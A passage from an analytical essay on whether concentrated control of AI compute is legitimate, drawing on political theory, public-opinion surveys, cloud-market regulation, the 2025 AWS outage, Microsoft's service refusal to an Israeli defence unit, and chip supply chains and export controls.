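Buchanan and Keohane wanted a standard of legitimacy that international institutions could realistically meet. *The politics of legitimacy in international institutions* (Schaffer, 2010) summarises their standard. Democratic states must continue to consent to the institution, outsiders must be able to get the information they need to judge it, and it must meet substantive criteria. These include not violating basic human rights, following its own rules, and providing benefits that states could not get without it. Buchanan and Keohane thought state consent alone was too weak a standard, since many governments do not represent their people, and that it was unrealistic to demand as much democracy as within a state.

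Republican political theory, which is unrelated to the American party, adds a different requirement. The philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as the absence of domination, and a person is dominated when someone else can interfere in their life at will. A slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could stop being kind at any time. By this standard, a company that has always treated people well can still dominate them if they have no way to contest its decisions.

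### From concentration to illegitimacy

The case against concentrated private control of compute has four premises:

1. Holders of compute make decisions that bind other people.
2. Those people cannot readily leave or contest the decisions.
3. Power of this kind needs public authorisation.
4. Owning the chips does not supply that authorisation.

If all four premises are true, the holders are exercising power they have no right to. Each premise is true of some people and decisions but not others.

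### Who is bound?

*Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (Lazar 2022) describes governing as setting and enforcing rules and shaping power relations among the governed. It points out that private companies do this wherever laws are missing or unenforced. States also make companies enforce some laws, such as copyright, by threatening them with large penalties. By this definition, a cloud provider governs its customers when it decides which training runs to host, and a developer governs its users when it decides what its model will refuse to do.

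People who neither rent chips nor use the models may be endangered by a reckless training run, but nobody has given them an order. *The Democratic Challenges Facing the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Erman and Furendal, 2025) suggests that AI should arguably be under democratic control because it affects everyone. That reason is too broad by itself, since a bakery's closure affects the whole street, yet the neighbours have no right to vote on it.

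A better reason is the size of the danger. Nuclear plants need permits because an accident could kill people nearby, even though the operators don't tell those people what to do. For the general public, then, the first premise should be that holders of compute can impose serious risks on others. That premise applies to dangerous training runs but not to most of what happens in a data centre.

### Leaving and contesting

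Someone who dislikes a chatbot's rules can switch to another in a few minutes, but a developer that needs a million chips may have no other supplier. The victim of a cyberattack carried out with an AI model may never have used the model and cannot avoid the harm by switching to another.

Concentration matters most for the developer, because each merger removes a possible supplier. The victim might be in just as much danger from a thousand small developers, so concentration matters less for them. The second premise therefore supports an objection to concentration only where more competition would give people a real alternative.

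Companies can reply that they already answer to the law and to their customers. Courts enforce their contracts, the FTC is investigating several of them, and the US government made Anthropic suspend two models in June 2026. Customers can leave a company they lose confidence in, but they rarely see the results of safety tests, and people who were never customers can't put pressure on a company this way.

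Companies also influence the laws meant to restrain them, as Zuckerberg and Huang did when they opposed the White House's plan for a joint regulator. In a 2026 Council on Foreign Relations survey of 350 experts, 75% expected non-state actors to gain leverage over the state. The experts also named regulatory capture, in which companies gain power over their own regulators, among their main concerns. The experts may be wrong, but companies that help choose their own legal restraints are not fully accountable under them.

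### Can good results justify control?

The third premise seems too strict if the holder does a good job. *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance* (Lefkowitz, 2016) argues that international institutions can have some legitimacy because of what they achieve, even if they are neither democratic nor the product of a fair agreement. If a cloud company saw a catastrophe coming and cut off the tenant responsible, few people would object that the company was unelected.

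But good results justify a single act more easily than a permanent power. A passenger may be right to pull a train's emergency brake, but that doesn't give them the right to drive the train. If the cloud company wants to decide every year which models are too dangerous to train, the public needs some way to check that it decides well. The company and its tenants hold most of the evidence, so even someone who cares only about results has reason to want outside inspection.

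Public authorisation does not require public ownership. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) suggests rules that governments and companies write together, binding legal limits on companies' own rulebooks, and ways for the people concerned to contest and shape those rules. A company could still own its chips under all of these.

### What ownership supplies

The law lets the owner of a chip decide who may use it, just as it lets a stadium owner throw out a spectator without consulting voters. This legal permission is itself a kind of public authorisation. But property law does not determine who may decide which risks a whole society runs.

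Companies can also point to consent, since every customer accepts their terms. Lazar agrees that consent has some role in making private digital power legitimate. But consent counts for less when customers have no good alternative, and people who never accepted the terms haven't given it.

Some companies have tried to make their own rules look more like public ones. Anthropic trains Claude on written principles that it calls a constitution. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) finds Anthropic's efforts promising but doubts that they can give AI systems robust legitimacy. The difficulty, according to *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, is that a company's constitution has no clear link to any political community, so good procedure can make the company's decisions less arbitrary but cannot authorise them. Erman and Furendal, in *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*,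 likewise conclude that technology companies may improve accountability and transparency but lack the right kind of authority to make global AI governance democratic.

A company can therefore improve its throughput legitimacy on its own, but it needs others to provide input legitimacy. The fourth premise is the hardest to dispute.

### Would a government be better?

Even if all four premises are true, they do not show that governments should hold the chips. A government can tax and imprison people, which no cloud company can do. Five rival companies can expose one another's failures and poach one another's customers, while a single national project has no domestic rival. Pettit condemns domination by the state as well as by private parties. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* warns that favoured suppliers have often captured national technology programmes.

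This objection shows that public ownership is not enough, but it does not rule out requiring authorisation. A legislature could license the five companies, limit what they may do and let courts hear challenges, without ending the rivalry between them. A ministry that ran all frontier training in secret would have a better claim to represent the public, but almost nobody could contest its decisions.

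### Three holders of compute

The standards lead to different conclusions about a private cloud provider, a secret national project and an international body in which some countries have more votes than others.

| Standard | Private cloud provider | Secret national project | International body with weighted votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation | Tenants sign contracts, but the public has no say | Voters choose the government but cannot judge the project | Governments choose to join, but some have little influence |
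| Procedure | The provider writes its own rules, and courts hear contract disputes | A few officials may inspect it | Depends on what the body publishes and who can appeal |
| Results | Can stop a tenant's run but may not know that it is dangerous | Can stop its own runs but reports on its own success | Can cover several countries if they obey |
| Power to contest | Tenants can sue, or leave if they find other chips | Almost none outside the government | States can object or withdraw, but individuals usually cannot |

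A cloud provider needs no special authority for most of what it does, such as refusing customers who don't pay. That changes if it starts deciding which AI models are safe enough to be allowed. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* grades legitimacy in four steps, from strong to failing. The lowest grade is for quasi-governmental power without democratic authorisation, where private actors make decisions without being accountable to the people affected. A provider that invented its own safety conditions for the whole industry would probably get that grade. It would do much better with the same chips if it applied conditions set by a regulator, as Sastry and colleagues suggest, and gave tenants reasons and a right of appeal.

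A **secret national project** has the best claim to input legitimacy because an elected government runs it, but secrecy removes much of what makes elections useful. Congress paid for the Manhattan Project, but only a handful of its members knew what the money was for. A committee with security clearance and a special court could restore some accountability, although voters would have to trust them without being able to check their work. Foreigners would also be exposed to the project's mistakes and would have no vote.

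A secret military project could still be popular, and so have sociological legitimacy, while failing most normative tests. Campus Technology's *Who Do We Trust to Develop and Manage AI?* (2019) describes a survey, now several years old, in which 49% of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in the US military to manage AI, compared with 30% for the civilian government.

For an **international body**, Buchanan and Keohane's standard fits best. It does not require equal votes, so a body with weighted voting could meet it. But if one member has enough votes to decide everything alone, the other members' consent means little. Members must also be free to leave, and a country that depended on the body for compute might not be able to leave in practice. The consent of undemocratic governments would add little to the body's legitimacy, even though their citizens would have to live with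 its decisions. The body would have a good claim to legitimacy if it published enough for outsiders to judge it and did something that no member could do alone, such as verifying that rival countries were keeping an agreement.

### Whom does the public trust?

Most Americans want somebody to oversee advanced AI. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* found that US voters preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 14%. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of 1,330 US citizens in February and March 2026, 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. In Britain, Ada Lovelace Institute polling found that 89% supported an independent regulator with enforcement powers, according to TechRound's *Public Don't Trust Tech Companies, Reports Find*.

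People agree much less about who should be in charge. The survey question closest to control over compute comes from *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND. In March and April 2025, it asked 2,000 US adults about increasingly capable AI systems: "who would you trust most to manage and operate them?" Respondents could choose the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight, or none of the above.

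The most popular answer was "none of the above". Among those who picked another option, more than half chose one of the two partnerships, although 72% of all respondents had rated the importance of American leadership in AI at six or more out of ten. In the regression, each extra point on the ten-point scale for the importance of monitoring went with about 23% higher odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above", and about 9% lower odds of choosing private firms.

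Sargent and colleagues interpret "none of the above" as having no opinion, but some respondents may have distrusted everyone on the list. In July 2026 YouGov surveyed 1,275 US adults for the Little Tech Association, a lobby group for smaller technology companies. According to Axios' *Americans say large tech companies have too much power* (2026), nearly half trusted none of the listed institutions to manage AI's development and deployment, and fewer than one in five trusted Big Tech to do it.

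The best international evidence comes from an experiment in seven countries. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, showed 14,239 adults nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether "government authorities" or "technology firms" would develop the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international. This let the researchers estimate how much each feature changed people's choices.

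Respondents chose safety over innovation by 12 percentage points. The preferences for governments over companies and for international over national rules were each only about a quarter as large, or roughly three points, and they differed between countries:

| Country | Who should develop the rules? | At what level? |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Technology firms, slightly | International |
| China | Government | National |
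| Germany | Government | International |
| India | No significant preference | International |
| South Africa | No significant preference | International |
| United Kingdom | Government | International |
| United States | Government | No clear preference |

Respondents preferred international rules in every country studied except the two with the most powerful AI industries. Respondents favoured government rules for AI in policing and warfare but had no clear preference between governments and companies for AI at work. The experiment measured preferences about who writes the rules, not about who should own or run the most powerful systems.

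In the United States, support for international control weakens when people think about what the country would give up. Fathom's *AI Governance* reports a spring 2026 survey that had people choose between pairs of principles. Respondents preferred international coordination on AGI to full US control by only 49% to 41%. They preferred public AI infrastructure to private companies by 50% to 37%, and shared decision-making to leaving decisions to companies by 53% to 35%. But only 36% considered it very important for the government to build public AI infrastructure.

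### Why the polls disagree

Fathom, a nonprofit, found that 61% of respondents trusted technology companies to ensure that AI has guardrails, more than three times the share that trusted Big Tech in the YouGov survey. Independent experts were trusted by 71%, federal agencies by 51% and elected officials by 37%. Fathom's respondents could say they trusted several groups, and the survey asked about "tech companies", a friendlier label than "Big Tech". Both sponsors also have policy goals. The Little Tech Association wants its members' largest competitors to have less power, and Fathom wants independent experts to have a formal role in oversight.

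Poll results also depend on which answers are offered. In a Fox News poll, more voters wanted AI overseen by the technology industry (28%) than by state governments (26%), Congress (24%) or the president (11%). The industry came first only because the pollsters split government into three options, which together got 61%.

Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports an autumn 2025 survey of 2,000 US adults on who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI. International scientific organisations came first, ahead of national regulators and independent scientific organisations, and the companies developing AI came fourth. Respondents who knew least about current AI put the companies first. The institute campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, and respondents read a description of the benefits and risks before answering.

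Trust in government also depends on who is governing. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and found that 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. About six in ten lacked confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly. *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (Pew Research Center) reports that the share of Democrats who lacked confidence in the government to regulate AI rose from 54% in 2024 to 74% in 2026, while the share of Republicans fell from 70% to 61%. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican between the two surveys. A national AI project might therefore lose the trust of many people in one party after an election, even if the project itself stayed the same.

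These American results do not apply everywhere. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that people in Southeast Asia are consistently the most likely to trust their own governments to regulate AI, while North Americans and Europeans are more sceptical.

### Concentration or general distrust?

Many people say they dislike concentrated power. In the YouGov survey, 71% thought technology companies had too much power. The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half* reports that 69% of 1,690 US adults supported making AI companies transfer half their stock to a public fund. But none of these surveys varies how many organisations hold compute while keeping everything else the same, so the results could reflect distrust of AI or of technology companies rather than dislike of concentration.

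In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 63% of respondents called a massive concentration of wealth and power a good reason not to develop AI that matches human experts. The other five risks, including mass unemployment and AI systems pursuing their goals in harmful ways, scored between 59% and 64%, so it is hard to tell whether respondents worried about concentration in particular or agreed with any serious argument against AI. British research described in Global Government Forum's *Troubling or trusted* found that many people's concerns about AI are closely tied to the power, profits and motives of technology companies, which makes worry about concentration even harder to separate from general concern about AI.

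The closest experiment concerns competition law. Perez-Truglia and Yusof gave 4,016 Americans information about one of five real cases against dominant companies, including Google, Meta and Apple. Respondents who learned the company's market share, which was between 60% and 84%, raised their estimates of it by 6.8 percentage points, but their support for action against the company barely changed. Among those who read that the company's dominance had harmed consumers, support for its opponents in court rose by 0.45 standard deviations, and the effect was still clear a month later. *Expert-Public Cleavages* (Short, Hill and Brown, 2025), a separate study of mergers, also found that the firms' size did not influence the public's judgment.

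People can support a lawsuit against a company without thinking it has no right to its power, and findings about market share may not apply to compute. A more direct test would describe the same AI systems, with the same safety record, to all respondents, but tell half of them that two companies controlled the chips and the other half that twenty did. It would then ask whether those companies had the right to decide how the chips were used. If the answers followed the pattern of the antitrust experiment, most people would tolerate concentrated compute until they connected it with some harm to themselves.

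## What does the cloud market show?

Regulators have spent several years looking for harm in cloud computing, where a few companies rent capacity to banks, public bodies and AI developers. They found that customers rarely leave their provider and that two providers have lasting power over the market. The market has also had a large accidental failure and a deliberate refusal of service, which offer some evidence of what happens to people who depend on someone else's computers.

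### Who supplies the cloud, and who can leave

In *Cloud services market investigation* (2025), Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided that competition in cloud services was not working well. British customers spent £10.5 billion on these services in 2024, and their spending had grown by nearly 30% a year since 2020.

The CMA examined infrastructure services, which rent out raw processing, storage and networking, and platform services, which add tools for building and running software. Its market-share figures cover Britain and the European Economic Area, while the worldwide figures come from CNA's *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper rules*.

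| Provider | Infrastructure, 2024 (CMA) | Platform, 2024 (CMA) | All cloud, worldwide, early 2026 (CNA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 30–40% | 10–20% | 28% |
| Microsoft | 30–40% | 20–30% | 21% |
| Google | 5–10% | 5–10% | 14% |

Amazon and Microsoft had earned returns well above their cost of capital for years, and the CMA expected their lead to last. The evidence from prices was less clear, since some had risen and others had fallen.

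Fewer than 1% of cloud customers switch providers in a year. One reason is egress fees, which cloud companies charge for moving data out of their systems. Another is that each cloud works differently, so a customer who leaves may have to rewrite software and retrain staff. Large customers often use several clouds but still spend most of their money with one.

Microsoft also sells software that its rivals' customers need, such as Windows Server. The CMA found that Microsoft sometimes charges Amazon and Google more for this software than it charges some of its own cloud customers. The CMA cleared two other practices, concluding that rivals can profitably compete against discounts for customers who promise to spend a certain amount, and that free credits for new customers do no harm at their present size.

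The CMA's figure of £500 million a year for the cost to British customers is an illustration that assumes prices are 5% too high. At that rate, customers would have paid £10.5 billion for services worth 10.5 ÷ 1.05 = £10 billion. The CMA did not measure the actual overcharge. An overcharge of 1% would cost customers about £104 million a year, and one of 10% about £955 million.

### Two regulators, two approaches

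The CMA's investigators recommended that its board prioritize investigating whether Amazon and Microsoft have "strategic market status" in the cloud. That status would let the CMA write rules for each company's conduct. The investigators called this the only effective remedy for all the problems they had found.

The board chose otherwise in March 2026. Its chair, Doug Gurr, who once ran Amazon's British business, took no part. *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026) explains that the CMA had obtained voluntary steps from both companies. Customers who switch get 180 days to move their data for free, up from 60 at Microsoft and 90 at Amazon. Customers who use two clouds side by side pay no more than cost for transfers between them, and the companies agreed to connect their data centres directly to each other's and to Google's.

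Tech Policy Press describes the commitments as non-binding, although Amazon and Microsoft promised to write the new transfer terms into customers' contracts. A customer could therefore sue over a wrongly charged fee, but the CMA could not fine the provider. The law firm Macfarlanes expected the decision to raise questions about whether the CMA was under-using its new powers.

Some of the steps also took the companies little extra effort, because they matched what the European Union's Data Act already required of them. Microsoft made no material progress on software licensing, where no such law required it to act. The CMA responded by formally investigating Microsoft's business software, and in October 2026 it proposed giving the company strategic market status in that area. A final decision is due by February 2027.

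At the same time, the CMA said both companies still had more to do in the cloud, and promised another update in spring 2027. Microsoft welcomed an "acknowledgement" that its position in the cloud did not justify the status, according to The Indian Express' *UK competition regulator targets Microsoft’s business software grip*. The CMA's announcement was more guarded, since it kept a full cloud investigation under review.

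In 2025, the European Commission announced three investigations under the Digital Markets Act (*Commission launches market investigations on cloud computing services*). Two were to determine whether Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds are "gatekeepers", meaning important gateways between businesses and their customers. The third was to assess whether the act's existing rules suit the cloud.

In June 2026, the Commission provisionally found that both clouds are gatekeepers, even though neither meets the act's numerical thresholds (*Commission reaches preliminary position*, 2026). It cited their investment, their entrenched users and the cost of switching to another provider. Amazon replied that customers had plenty of choice and that the Data Act already covered the problem, according to ITPro's *AWS says cloud market gatekeeper designation risks ‘deterring European investment and innovation’*.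 Microsoft objected that regulators were ignoring Google's growing power.

On 30 November 2026, CNA reported that two people with direct knowledge of the matter expected the Commission to confirm its view within weeks. Amazon and Microsoft would then have six months to comply with duties such as letting customers move their data and limiting how they favour their own products. The Commission can fine gatekeepers up to 10% of their worldwide turnover.

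The British arrangement provides the information and debate that Bovens's test of accountability requires, because the CMA monitors internal company data and asks both companies to explain themselves. But the CMA can impose consequences only by starting a formal process that could take many months. Designation in Europe would add the power of judgment that the British arrangement lacks.

The regulators also differ about AI. In July 2025 the CMA found that AI played a limited role in customers' choice of provider. Eleven months later, the European Commission called it a "decisive factor". Both could have been right at the time, since the CMA had expected AI to become more important.

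### When the landlord is also an investor

AI developers have closer ties to their cloud providers than most customers do. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a January 2025 staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The FTC put the total investment at more than $20 billion. The staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law.

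According to the FTC, the cloud companies received equity, a share of revenue, and certain rights to consultation, control and exclusivity. The developers also had to spend a large part of the investment on their partner's cloud. If a provider invests $4 billion and the developer must spend three-quarters of it on that provider's services, the provider gets $3 billion back as sales and keeps its stake. The developer gets scarce chips but can't spend most of the money with a cheaper supplier.

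The partnerships can also give a provider technical and business information that other companies lack, which could help it notice a safety problem early. But the provider earns money from the developer's growth, both by renting it compute and as an investor, so it has a reason to keep quiet about a problem. It also builds competing models, which gives the developer a reason to tell it as little as possible.

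### Renting from several providers

These ties loosened as the developers came to need more computing capacity than any single cloud provider could supply. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider until January 2025, when it accepted a right of first refusal on new capacity instead. It gave up that right in October 2025, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Within a week, OpenAI had signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon.

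Anthropic added another compute supplier in 2026 when it rented Colossus 1 from SpaceX. The site has about a quarter as much compute as Epoch AI estimates Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. A developer that rents equally from four companies would lose 25% of its compute if one of them cut it off, while a developer that rents from only one company would lose all of it.

Even so, the remaining 75% could not easily take over the missing work. Anthropic uses Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Nvidia's chips, and software written for one often needs substantial changes to run well on another. While chips are scarce, the other cloud providers may also have no spare capacity.

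Egress fees get much of the regulators' attention but hardly matter to frontier AI developers. At nine cents a gigabyte, moving 100 petabytes would cost $9 million, which is tiny compared with Anthropic's rent to SpaceX. The British and European remedies could help a hospital change provider without doing much for a frontier developer, whose problem is finding another few hundred thousand chips.

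Spreading the work across providers also means that each one sees less of it. A provider that hosted all of a developer's training could follow a model's progress through the developer's computing bills. If one provider hosts the pretraining and another the reinforcement learning, neither can tell from its own records how large the whole effort was.

### The Amazon outage of October 2025

Late on 19 October 2025, software in Amazon's Northern Virginia data centres lost contact with DynamoDB, a database that many of Amazon's own services rely on. Computers find each other through the domain name system, which works like a telephone directory. According to Amazon's published account of the outage, one program prepared new directory entries for the database, and three independent copies of a second program applied them. Amazon ran three copies so that the system would survive the loss of one.

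That night, one copy ran unusually slowly and replaced a new set of entries with an old one. Another copy then deleted the old set because it was out of date, which left the database with no entry at all. The software could not repair the mistake, so engineers had to fix it by hand. The extra copies that protected Amazon against a breakdown also made this fault possible.

The engineers restored the entry in under three hours, but the failure had already spread. The system that starts new virtual servers depended on DynamoDB, and when the database returned, the backlog was too large for that system to catch up. Some of the equipment that distributes traffic between servers then began to fail. Most services did not return to normal until about fourteen and a half hours after the outage began.

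The outage disrupted Snapchat, the messaging app Signal, Lloyds Bank and the website of Britain's tax authority. Lloyds customers had no contract with Amazon and probably didn't know that their bank relied on computers in Virginia. The outage was a common-mode failure, since all these organisations relied on the same component.

Using two clouds can reduce downtime. If each is down 0.2% of the time, or about 17.5 hours a year, and their failures are independent, they will be down together for only about two minutes a year. The CMA gives resilience as one reason to make clouds easier to combine. But the customer has to keep a working copy of its service on both, which is expensive, and the failures are less independent if both copies rely on the same login system.

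The outage is more relevant to AI inference than to training. Virtual servers that were already running kept working, so a training run in progress might have continued, but a chatbot that needed the database or extra servers could have failed. A one-day interruption to training would also endanger few people, while hospitals or power companies that came to rely on an AI model might need it every hour.

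### Microsoft's refusal of service

Amazon's engineers cut customers off by accident, but Microsoft deliberately disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry in September 2025.

In August, *The Guardian*, working with two Israeli publications, had reported that the military intelligence agency Unit 8200 was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on a huge scale. Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the inquiry had found evidence for parts of the report. He cited the company's terms of service, which prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

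Microsoft had looked at its own business records, such as bills and internal messages, but not at the ministry's stored data. Those records can show that a customer is buying a lot of storage in the Netherlands, but not whose calls are in it. Microsoft had announced in May 2025 that an earlier review had found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza. It changed course only after journalists published details that the review had missed.

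Microsoft's executives made the decision under rules the company had written, after an inquiry it had paid for. No court or regulator is known to have reviewed the decision. The ministry could complain to Microsoft or perhaps sue over its contract. The Palestinians whose calls were at issue had no contract and depended on reporters, campaigners and protesting employees to make their case.

Someone who thinks Microsoft was right can still worry about domination in Pettit's sense. A provider that can withdraw services from a foreign government's ministry under its own terms could also withdraw them from a court or a newspaper. Microsoft gave public reasons, which is more than many companies do, but it had no duty to give them or to hear an appeal.

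The refusal may also have had limited effect. *The Guardian* reported that the unit had quickly moved its data elsewhere, and its sources said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud. As long as there are several providers, a customer can get around one company's refusal. A joint refusal by all of them would be hard to evade, but a few companies would then be deciding which parts of a government could use modern computing.

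### Cloud providers as intermediaries

Heim and colleagues propose that cloud providers act on behalf of regulators in four ways: protecting AI models from theft, keeping records, verifying who customers are and what they do, and enforcing rules against violators. Microsoft chose its own grounds for refusing service, but under public rules a provider would no longer do so.

Cloud companies are well placed to identify customers because they already collect payment details and bill for every hour of use. The US government has been trying to make them do it more thoroughly since January 2021, when President Trump's Executive Order 13984 directed the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies verify their foreign customers. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed the department to also require reports on foreign customers who train large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

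The department proposed a rule covering both in January 2024. It would have required cloud companies to collect each foreign customer's name, address, means of payment and IP addresses, and to make sure foreign resellers did the same. The Biden administration left office without finishing the rule, and Trump then revoked the order that called for the training reports. His own 2021 order remained in force, so the department could still require identity checks, but it does not appear to have issued a final rule.

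Even the full proposal would not have covered the most capable models, because it applied only to foreign customers, and OpenAI and Anthropic are American. American developers had a separate duty to report their own large training runs, but it ended when Executive Order 14110 was revoked.

A broader rule that covered every cloud customer would still leave a large gap. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI mostly use compute that their parent companies own. By Epoch AI's medians, those three had about 52% of the five leading developers' compute (3.19 million of 6.13 million H100-equivalents). No independent cloud provider could report on that share. The parent companies could report on their own labs, but that would again be self-reporting.

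Renting from several providers creates another gap. Suppose regulators require reports on any model whose training takes more than 10²⁶ operations, and a developer splits one training run across three providers, with 4 × 10²⁵ operations on each. The total is 1.2 × 10²⁶, but each provider's share is too small to trigger a report. Banks face the same problem when criminals split a large payment into small ones. To solve it, providers would have to report smaller amounts to one office that could add them up, and that office would hold a record of every developer's work.

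Providers also have reasons not to enforce rules against their biggest tenants. Reporting a tenant might cost a provider billions in rent. Without a final rule, a provider that overlooks a dangerous training run faces no penalty comparable to the heavy fine a bank risks for overlooking money laundering. Above all, the proposal needs a law that makes providers report and punishes them if they don't.

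### How much carries over to frontier AI

The cloud market gives only mixed support to the claim that companies coordinate more easily when there are few of them. In Ivaldi and colleagues' model, two firms can cooperate much more easily than ten. Amazon and Microsoft together supply 60–80% of the infrastructure market, yet the CMA found that each held market power on its own. In software licensing, Microsoft was using its power against Amazon.

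Their small number did help the regulator. The CMA expected measures aimed at just two companies to benefit most British cloud customers directly, and eight months after its decision it had won concessions from both. However, dropping a transfer fee costs a company far less than halting a training run, and European law had already brought about part of the change. The episode is evidence that a regulator can get small changes quickly when it has few companies to deal with. Whether it could get expensive changes the same way is untested, and Microsoft's resistance on licensing is a reason for doubt.

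Cloud market shares are also a poor guide to who owns AI compute. The CMA treats AI chips as a separate service that cannot substitute for ordinary cloud infrastructure, and it says their users are mostly a small number of AI developers. Google had only 5–10% of the cloud infrastructure market but owned roughly a quarter of the world's AI compute. Meta, one of the largest owners of AI chips, is not on the CMA's list of cloud providers. A regulator that used cloud shares to decide whom to watch would therefore scrutinize some companies too closely and overlook others.

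The cases are more informative about accountability, because they show whose complaints are heard. Customers have contracts, and competition authorities can act when those customers pay too much or cannot switch providers. Neither contracts nor competition authorities give a say to people outside the contract, such as a bank's customers during an outage or civilians under surveillance. A bystander endangered by a training run would also have no say, even if the European Commission designated every large cloud company a gatekeeper.

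Providers would probably be less willing to act against a frontier developer than Microsoft's refusal suggests. Microsoft disabled some services for one unit and kept its other business with the ministry. To act against Anthropic, Amazon would have to cut off a major tenant in which it also invests.

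## What does the chip market show?

Cloud companies compete, but nearly all of them get their AI chips from the same supply chain, where one company often has most of the market at each step. Since 2022 the US government has used that supply chain to decide which countries and companies may have the most advanced chips. Its export controls are the most complete real example of centralised control over compute, because the government can block chip sales in much of the world while owning almost none of the chips.

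### From lithography to software

Engineers at companies such as Nvidia design AI chips, using specialised software to lay out the transistors, the tiny switches that do a chip's arithmetic. Nvidia has no chip factories, so it pays TSMC in Taiwan to make the chips.

TSMC prints the design onto silicon with lithography machines from ASML. The most advanced of these use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, whose short wavelength allows very fine patterns. ASML's two main rivals, Nikon and Canon, have never made EUV work commercially. ASML in turn depends on specialized suppliers. It has bought a maker of light sources and a 24.9% stake in the Carl Zeiss subsidiary that makes its optical parts.

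Each processor then goes into a package with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies data fast enough to keep the processor from sitting idle. Programmers control the finished chip through software. Nvidia's software, CUDA, has become the industry standard, which makes Nvidia's chips harder to replace.

The OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure*, written for an organisation of mostly rich countries, gives these shares, mainly for 2024 and 2025:

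| Stage | Leading supplier | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design software | Cadence, Synopsys and Arm | Over 60% together |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | 100% |
| Making AI chips | TSMC | 99% |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix | Over 50% |
| Graphics processing units (GPUs) for AI | Nvidia | Over 80% |

TSMC's figure is the company's own claim from 2024. Nvidia's share covers only GPUs, the type of chip it sells, and leaves out Google's TPUs. Newer figures are scarce, but the same companies still lead. *Taiwan at the Core* (2026), a Taiwanese government publication, says Taiwan has over 78% of the world market for making other companies' chips. In August 2026, the credit insurer Atradius still described AI hardware as particularly dependent on Nvidia, ASML and TSMC.

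These positions are very profitable. Nvidia's gross margin is over 70%, so a chip that sells for $100 costs it less than $30 to supply. The OECD thinks collusion is relatively unlikely at the most advanced steps, partly because a company so far ahead can often earn monopoly profits legally on its own.

### Google's and Amazon's own chips

Nvidia has less power over Google and Amazon because they design their own chips. Epoch AI estimates that Google's TPUs made up nearly a fifth of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Nvidia had no say in who used them. Anthropic, which uses TPUs and Amazon's Trainium as well as Nvidia's chips, can bargain with three suppliers. Smaller developers have less choice, because custom chips usually suit a particular purpose and, according to the OECD, customers have typically had to rent them through the owner's cloud.

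None of this reduces the industry's dependence on TSMC, because its 99% share includes custom chips. A developer that replaces Nvidia's chips with Google's changes the designer, the software and the company that takes the profit, but not the factory. If an earthquake or a blockade stopped TSMC's production, supplies of new Nvidia, TPU and Trainium chips would all run out. Chips already in data centres would keep working, so the companies that owned the most would gain an advantage.

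Samsung competes for orders to make custom chips, and Intel has reportedly begun large-scale production of advanced chips in the United States after investing $32 billion. If TSMC's claim was right, neither made a noticeable share of AI chips in 2024.

### Export controls from 2022 to 2025

From 7 October 2022, exporters needed a licence to send advanced AI chips, computers containing them and certain chipmaking equipment to China, according to *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. Fox News' *Democrats warn Trump green-lighting Nvidia AI chip sales could boost China’s military* reports that officials told Nvidia they were worried about military use.

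Nvidia responded by designing slower chips that stayed within the limits. After the government tightened the rules in late 2023, Nvidia began selling China the H20. The H100 is 3.3 to 6.7 times as fast, depending on the type of calculation, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*.

In December 2024 the US government added controls on high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment. It also extended its jurisdiction to more products made outside the United States, as Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) explains. This matters because companies based in the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea control several of the chokepoints.

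President Biden's last major rule, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, went much further. It required licences for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into tiers. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports that the rule put 18 countries in the top tier and set allocations for many others. The rule also controlled exports of advanced models' weights. If it had lasted, American officials would have set how many advanced chips most of the world could buy.

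Companies had until 15 May to comply. Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Capacity Media's *US eases AI chip exports for allies, cracks down on Huawei hardware* reports that the administration planned to negotiate with each country separately. Within hours, Nvidia and AMD, its closest rival in GPUs, announced large sales to Saudi Arabia.

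### Licences for the H20 and H200

The administration initially restricted the H20 as well. In April 2025 it required a licence for every sale to China, which stopped most of the trade. It relented in July, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government about 15% of their revenue from such chips in China.

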